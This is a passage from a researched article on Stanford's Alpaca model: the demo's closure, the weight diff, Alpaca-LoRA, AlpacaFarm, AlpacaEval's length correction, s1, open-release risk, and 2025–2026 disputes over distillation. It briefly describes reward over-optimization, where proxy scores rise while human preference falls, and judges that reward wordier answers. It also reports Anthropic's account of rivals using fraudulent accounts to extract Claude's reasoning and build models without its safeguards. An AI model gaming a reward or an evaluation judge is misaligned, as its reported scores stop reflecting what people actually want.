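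None of these articles describes a harmful or false answer that a member of the public got from the demo. Futurism's examples, the Tanzanian capital and a confident explanation of why 42 is the best random seed, came from the group's own announcement. The group had warned on launch day that Alpaca seemed to hallucinate even more than text-davinci-003, and opened the demo anyway. The group could still have found the problem worse than expected once thousands of people were using the demo, or used "content filters" loosely to cover false answers. But the phrase ordinarily refers to filters for offensive or dangerous text, which the demo's filter was meant to stop. It is therefore fair to summarize the statement as citing safety and cost, but the claim that the demo was withdrawn for hallucinating is a guess.

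The Stanford group had also told people on March 13 that its safety measures were inadequate, so the closure didn't reveal a new weakness. The public record doesn't show whether the group closed the demo because it had seen how badly the filter worked or because it was no longer willing to pay for a demo with a known problem.

In *Stanford Closes Meta LLaMA-Based Alpaca Generative AI Demo* (2023), the trade site Voicebot compared the closure to Meta's withdrawal of its demo of Galactica, a language model for writing academic papers. Meta opened that demo in November 2022 and closed it after three days of ridicule over nonsensical and problematic essays. Alpaca's demo lasted more than twice as long and closed with no comparable scandal in the coverage. Voicebot suggested that the Galactica episode may have been part of why Meta offered LLaMA only to researchers. That is plausible, but Voicebot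 had no statement from Meta to support it.

### What stayed public, and the weight diff

The closure affected only the demo. The data, the generation code and the training code remained on GitHub. Reporters misstated what was still available. Jeffrey wrote that people could still retrieve the model from GitHub, though the weights weren't there. Other people had already made their own working copies when Gizmodo wrote that nobody could access one anymore.

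A month after the launch, the group released its own version of the weights as a weight diff, the difference between Alpaca's weights and LLaMA's. The upload history of Tatsu Lab's *alpaca-7b-wdiff* (2023) shows that the files were added to Hugging Face on April 13. The European Open Source AI Index, which tracks how open AI models are, attributes this choice to Alpaca being based on LLaMA. Publishing the full weights would have given an altered copy of Meta's model to people Meta hadn't approved. To use the diff, users needed their own copy of LLaMA's weights.

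The arithmetic is simple. The script by Li (2023), one of the five students, goes through the two models and subtracts each LLaMA weight from the matching Alpaca weight:

D = W(Alpaca) − W(LLaMA).

To restore Alpaca, the user adds the LLaMA weights back:

W(LLaMA) + D = W(Alpaca).

Suppose one weight is 0.5231 in LLaMA and 0.5228 in Alpaca. The diff holds −0.0003, which a user with LLaMA can add to the original weight to recover 0.5228. A user without LLaMA has only a few billion small differences from unknown weights, which won't run as a language model.

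Under Stanford's instructions, the user converts Meta's weights to Hugging Face's format, downloads the diff, and runs the script. The script then adds up all the restored weights and checks that the total is about 50,637.18, which should catch many damaged files, though Li noted in the code that this isn't a rigorous test. The diff let the Stanford group avoid distributing LLaMA itself. But the check doesn't show whether the user got LLaMA from Meta or from the leaked torrent, so anyone who had downloaded the leak could restore Alpaca too.

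The published diff covers only the 7B model, not the 13B version. In the README, the Stanford team still promises to release the weights "if we are given permission" by LLaMA's creators, and doesn't say whether Meta ever replied. The diff has the same CC BY-NC 4.0 license as the data, so commercial use is still prohibited. The model restored from the diff doesn't include the demo's watermark or moderation filter.

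## Copies, later research and academic release practice (2023 to 2026)

People could try an independent copy of Alpaca about a week before Stanford's demo went offline. Eric J. Wang, a Stanford graduate, began publishing *Alpaca-LoRA* (2023) on March 13, the day Alpaca launched, and labeled its instructions "Ready to go" the next afternoon. By that evening, *Alpaca-LoRA* linked to a trained model that visitors could run on Google's Colab service. On March 16, Replicate published a guide to retraining Alpaca.

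Wang also cut the hardware that training needed. Instead of updating every weight, as the Stanford group had, he used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves LLaMA's weights alone and trains a small addition to some of them. Where the original model uses a square table of weights W, the adapted model uses

W + BA.

If W has d rows and d columns, B has d rows and only r columns, and A has r rows and d columns. Training changes only A and B. With d = 4,096 and r = 8, W has about 16.8 million weights, while A and B together have 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Wang's training ran within five hours on one consumer graphics card.

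He put the small tables on Hugging Face. Like Stanford's later weight diff, they are useless without LLaMA. *Alpaca-LoRA* told users to supply their own base model and gave as an example a copy on Hugging Face from an account that wasn't Meta's.

The Stanford Daily reported that by April 2, more than 2,400 GitHub users had made their own versions of Stanford's repository, and Hugging Face was hosting a live demo of Wang's model. Closing the Stanford demo did not affect these copies, which ran on other people's hardware.

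### What outsiders made of it

In *Stanford Alpaca, and the Acceleration of on-Device Large Language Model Development*, Simon Willison was more interested in how Alpaca's low cost fitted with two other recent developments than in its license. He wrote that LLaMA had shown that openly available text was enough to train a model of GPT-3's class, that a program called llama.cpp could run one on a home computer, and that Alpaca had made instruction tuning affordable too. He cautioned that the near-tie with text-davinci-003 had probably come from the full 13-gigabyte model, and that he had seen no robust comparison with the 4-gigabyte compressed version that people were running at home.

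Douwe Kiela welcomed the work, telling The Stanford Daily that one of the safest ways forward was to make sure the technology "is not in too few hands". Alpaca only partly achieved this, because its base model came from Meta and its training answers came from OpenAI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on Twitter that any firm selling access to its model also gives rivals the means to copy its instruction tuning. A rival with its own base model can collect the answers and train on them, without paying people to write any. Even if a court enforced the ban on competing models, which nobody had yet tested, copies would circulate through file sharing. He expected profits to go to companies that had some other advantage, hid what their models produced, or could sue successfully. His argument is convincing for instruction tuning, but his further claim that a rival could "nearly-clone" the model looks too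 strong after the Berkeley study, in which broad imitation didn't carry over knowledge or programming ability.

### AlpacaFarm

Hashimoto told The Stanford Daily that the interesting work was in "developing methods on top of Alpaca". In May 2023 all eight members of the Alpaca team and Jimmy Ba of the University of Toronto published the first such work, *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), which dealt with the training stage that Alpaca had skipped. In this stage, which companies often add after instruction tuning, people compare pairs of answers and the model learns from their choices. Human comparisons cost about $300 per thousand, so few academics could afford to try several methods.

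AlpacaFarm replaces the people with language models:

1. Researchers train LLaMA 7B on 10,000 of Alpaca's records.
2. The resulting model writes pairs of answers to another 10,000 instructions.
3. A pool of 13 simulated raters, made from several OpenAI models and prompts, picks the better answer in each pair. The software then reverses a quarter of the choices at random.
4. Researchers train a new model on the choices. The simulated raters, without the random reversals, compare its answers with text-davinci-003's on 805 instructions.

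A thousand simulated choices for training cost $6. The simulator used for evaluation agreed with the majority of three human raters 65% of the time, about as often as another human did (66%).

The deliberate errors in step 3 serve a purpose. Many of these methods first train a reward model, which learns to predict the raters' choices as a score, R. The method that did best, PPO, then adjusts the language model to maximize

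average R − β × (distance from the starting model),

where β sets the penalty for drifting too far. R is only an estimate of what people want. If training pushes it up for too long, the scores keep rising while human raters start to like the answers less. The noisy raters reproduced this decline. A single GPT-4 rater, which was more consistent than people are, did not, and would have misled researchers into training for too long.

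To check the simulator, Dubois and colleagues repeated the work with human raters. The two rankings of 11 systems had a correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 without the systems that the group hadn't trained itself. These are some of the win rates against text-davinci-003:

| Model | Simulated raters | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, no further training | 11.3% | 6.5% |
| LLaMA 7B with 10,000 Alpaca records | 36.7% | 44.3% |
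| Alpaca 7B, all 52,000 records | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| 10,000 records, then PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| ChatGPT, told to keep answers short | 61.4% | 52.9% |

Alpaca clearly lost this test, with 40.7%. That is a useful correction to the 90-to-89 result, because this test had more than three times as many instructions and the raters were paid crowdworkers who hadn't built the model. The table also suggests that most of the $500 dataset was unnecessary, since 10,000 records worked about as well as 52,000.

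The PPO model's apparent win over ChatGPT is weak evidence that it was better, because both kinds of rater preferred longer answers and ChatGPT had been instructed to keep its answers short. In a related automatic test without that instruction, ChatGPT won 89% of comparisons, compared with 44% for the PPO model.

*AlpacaFarm* also contains the best evidence that the public demo had research value. Dubois and colleagues picked 200 instructions that visitors had typed into the demo and found that models' scores on these correlated closely with their scores on the 805 public ones (r² = 0.97). The demo's terms of use prevented them from publishing the visitors' instructions. They had removed anything toxic or unsafe, so the results don't show how well the content filter performed.

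### AlpacaEval and the length of answers

The automatic test grew into a public leaderboard called AlpacaEval. For each of the 805 instructions, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answer with a reference answer, also from GPT-4 Turbo, and estimates the probability that the model's answer is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities.

Developers could raise their AlpacaEval scores just by making their models wordier. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) reported in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers fell from 50% to 22.9% when it was asked to be concise, and rose to 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible.

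Hashimoto, Liang and their two co-authors corrected for this with a regression. They modeled the judge's preference as

P(model wins) = logistic(quality + φ × tanh(ΔL / s) + difficulty).

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the usual spread of that difference, and φ is how strongly length sways the judge for that model. The tanh function flattens out, so the thousandth extra word counts for less than the tenth. The last term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. After fitting the formula to the leaderboard's data, they set the length term to zero and recalculated every win rate.

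If two answers are equally good, φ is 1, and one answer is longer by s, the length term is 0.76 and the longer answer wins 68% of the time. Without the term, it wins 50% of the time.

The correction shrank GPT-4 Turbo's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on votes from real users, from 0.94 to 0.98. That increase is based on 38 models and is just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that Arena voters may reward style over accuracy, so closer agreement with them doesn't show that AlpacaEval measures accuracy. Alpaca 7B itself scored 2.6% before the correction and 5.9% after it, measured against the much stronger baseline in use by 2024.

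### s1: a thousand examples

In January 2025 Hashimoto and Liang returned to imitating other models at low cost, this time models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking produce reasoning and an answer for each. They dropped badly formatted questions and any that either of two smaller models could solve. From the remaining 24,496 they drew 1,000 across 50 subjects, favoring those with long reasoning.

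| | Alpaca (2023) | s1 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | LLaMA 7B, a base model | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, already instruction-tuned |
| Training examples | 52,002 | 1,000 |
| Source of the answers | text-davinci-003 | Gemini Flash Thinking |
| Final training | 24 A100-hours, under $100 | About 7 H100-hours, $20 to $50 |
| Published | Data, code and a weight diff | Data, code and full weights |

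The cost figures for s1 come from press reports. TechSpot put the rented computing at under $50, and BGR reported a Stanford engineer's estimate of about $20. Both figures cover the final 26-minute training run and leave out the work of having Gemini answer all 59,029 questions.

The s1 model also used a technique called budget forcing. When the model is about to stop reasoning, the software blocks the stop marker and adds the word "Wait", which often leads the model to recheck its work. On the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition, the starting model solved 8. After training it solved 15, and with budget forcing 17 (56.7%), compared with the 44.6% that OpenAI had reported for o1-preview. Training on 1,000 randomly chosen examples instead gave a score of 11. Training on all 59,000 gave 16 and took 394 processor-hours, though a 30-problem test is too small to separate that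 score from s1's.

The group's automated grading marked only 53.6% of the 1,000 training answers as correct. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned to reason during its original training and that the examples brought out this ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which builds on s1, takes the same view and treats budget forcing as an early case of moving computation from training to search. This explanation fits with Hashimoto's remark about Alpaca's bottleneck, but Qwen's earlier instruction tuning may also have contributed.

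The licensing problem also returned. The Verge's *Researchers trained an OpenAI rival in half an hour* pointed out that Google's terms forbid using the Gemini interface to develop competing models. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the follow-up model, s1.1, used reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 instead of Gemini. That removed Google's output from the data, though Muennighoff and colleagues present s1.1 simply as the better model.

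Taori and colleagues had reasoned through the risks of publishing Alpaca, while the three-sentence impact statement in *s1* praises openness and mentions no risks.

### Marginal risk, item by item

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani, Liang and 22 co-authors from universities, companies and civil society offered a more systematic way to think about release. They asked how much an open model adds to the harm that people can already do without it, which they call the marginal risk. To assess it, an analyst names a specific misuse and who would attempt it, describes the existing risk and defenses, looks for evidence that open models make things worse, considers how easily defenses could adapt, and states what remains uncertain.

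The test is meant for models with widely available weights, but the same question applies to everything Stanford published. In March 2023, someone who wanted to produce misleading text in bulk could already use ChatGPT or pay for text-davinci-003, at the risk of OpenAI closing the account. The leaked LLaMA carried no such risk but took skill to prompt. Spam filters and social media moderators could catch some of the output whichever model wrote it.

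- **The demo** added very little. It offered a weaker model than ChatGPT behind a similar filter, and Stanford could switch it off. Its more obvious danger was misinforming ordinary visitors, which the test doesn't cover because it deals only with deliberate misuse.
- **The data** saved a copier up to $500 and the need for an OpenAI account. The *AlpacaFarm* results suggest that about $100 worth would have done, though nobody knew that at the time.
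- **The code** saved a competent engineer some time. It mattered more to people who couldn't have written it, but they would still have needed suitable hardware and LLaMA.
- **The weights** added almost nothing by the time Stanford published the diff in April. Wang's version had been available for a month, and both required LLaMA.

By this reasoning, the LLaMA leak helped bad actors more than anything Stanford released. This is a judgment, since nobody measured how people misused Alpaca. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that their test can't settle whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh benefits against risks and misses dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

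### The case against open release

Kapoor and colleagues concede the central objection, that "open release of model weights is irreversible". Meta had already tried to recall LLaMA and failed.

Another problem with measuring each release against what is already public is that small increases in risk can add up to a total that nobody would have accepted at the start. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to boiling a frog. Alpaca looks harmless next to the leaked LLaMA, and Alpaca-LoRA looks harmless next to Alpaca. The report's remedy is to decide in advance how much total risk is tolerable, which none of the groups in this chain of releases had done.

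*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) described how attackers could use open models for disinformation, phishing and attacks on infrastructure. Kapoor and colleagues found that six of the seven misuse studies they checked, including this one, didn't establish that open models increased the risk. That doesn't show open models are safe, and Kapoor and colleagues say the research was too limited to measure the added risk in most cases.

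The Stanford group had hoped that publishing Alpaca's recipe would quickly prompt work on defenses. Copies appeared within a day or two, while the group's own next paper was about making models more helpful and excluded unsafe questions from its test on demo data. That work was still relevant to safety, because the same training methods can teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Alpaca was probably too weak to need urgent defenses, but developers of a much stronger model would need them in place before publishing its recipe.

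### Review boards and Marin

The public accounts of Alpaca and s1 mention no outside board of the kind Liang and colleagues proposed in 2022. This doesn't rule out an unpublished process at Stanford or a working one at another university. But the norms that the board was supposed to produce still didn't exist in February 2024, when Kapoor and colleagues wrote that the division of responsibility for safety between developers and users of open models "lacks established norms". Liang and Bommasani co-wrote both papers.

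Researchers on Liang's later project, Marin, propose experiments publicly on GitHub and share the code, data and training records as they go, including those from failed runs. Outsiders can therefore object before a model is trained, although nobody has the formal power to stop it. Marin also trains its own base models, whereas Alpaca was limited by its dependence on another developer's. The name of Marin's 2026 model, 535B-A23B, indicates 535 billion weights, of which about 23 billion are active for any one token. Work on that scale costs far more than Alpaca's $600 budget, which helps explain why a nonprofit with full-time staff now supports the project.

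### The disputes over distillation

By 2025 people usually called model imitation "distillation", and it had become a diplomatic issue. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that it had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Newsday. In February 2026 OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distill its models through "new, obfuscated methods", according to Defense One (2026).

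The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for 13 million of these, about 250 times the number of records in Alpaca's dataset. One of DeepSeek's techniques was to ask Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, the kind of material that s1 had taken from Gemini.

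Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method in general but objects to rivals distilling its models without permission. It also argues that models built this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. The Berkeley imitations picked up some of ChatGPT's refusals, so safeguards can carry over, but a developer who wants only the abilities has little reason to include refusals in the training data.

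Anthropic responded with software that looks for suspicious patterns of use, shared its findings with other companies, and began work on making Claude's outputs less useful for training. It also tightened checks on educational accounts, which fraudsters had exploited. These checks could make work like Alpaca harder for honest academics. Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that in October 2026 Anthropic also stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation in ways that could expose Claude's reasoning.

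The US government has moved more slowly. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that in April 2026 a House committee advanced a bill that would require a public list of offenders and allow, but not require, sanctions against them. The next day the White House science office promised to share information with AI companies and to "explore" ways of holding foreign actors accountable. Companies were unsure how much information antitrust law let them share with one another. In a separate memorandum, the president told the military and intelligence agencies to protect advanced models from distillation, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. Zhou writes that, as of mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese developer of open models on its trade blacklist over the accusations.

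Distillation itself is not illegal, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne. Chinese officials defend distillation as standard practice. In one case Reuters described, which closely resembles s1, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples, and used them to train a Qwen model. The campaigns that Anthropic described differ from such academic work in their scale and use of fake accounts. US officials think distillation is the main reason Chinese models have caught up, but people familiar with the Chinese companies told Reuters that engineering, algorithms and data mattered too.

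According to The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*, many Chinese developers responded to OpenAI's and Anthropic's new barriers against distillation by turning to Google's Gemini.
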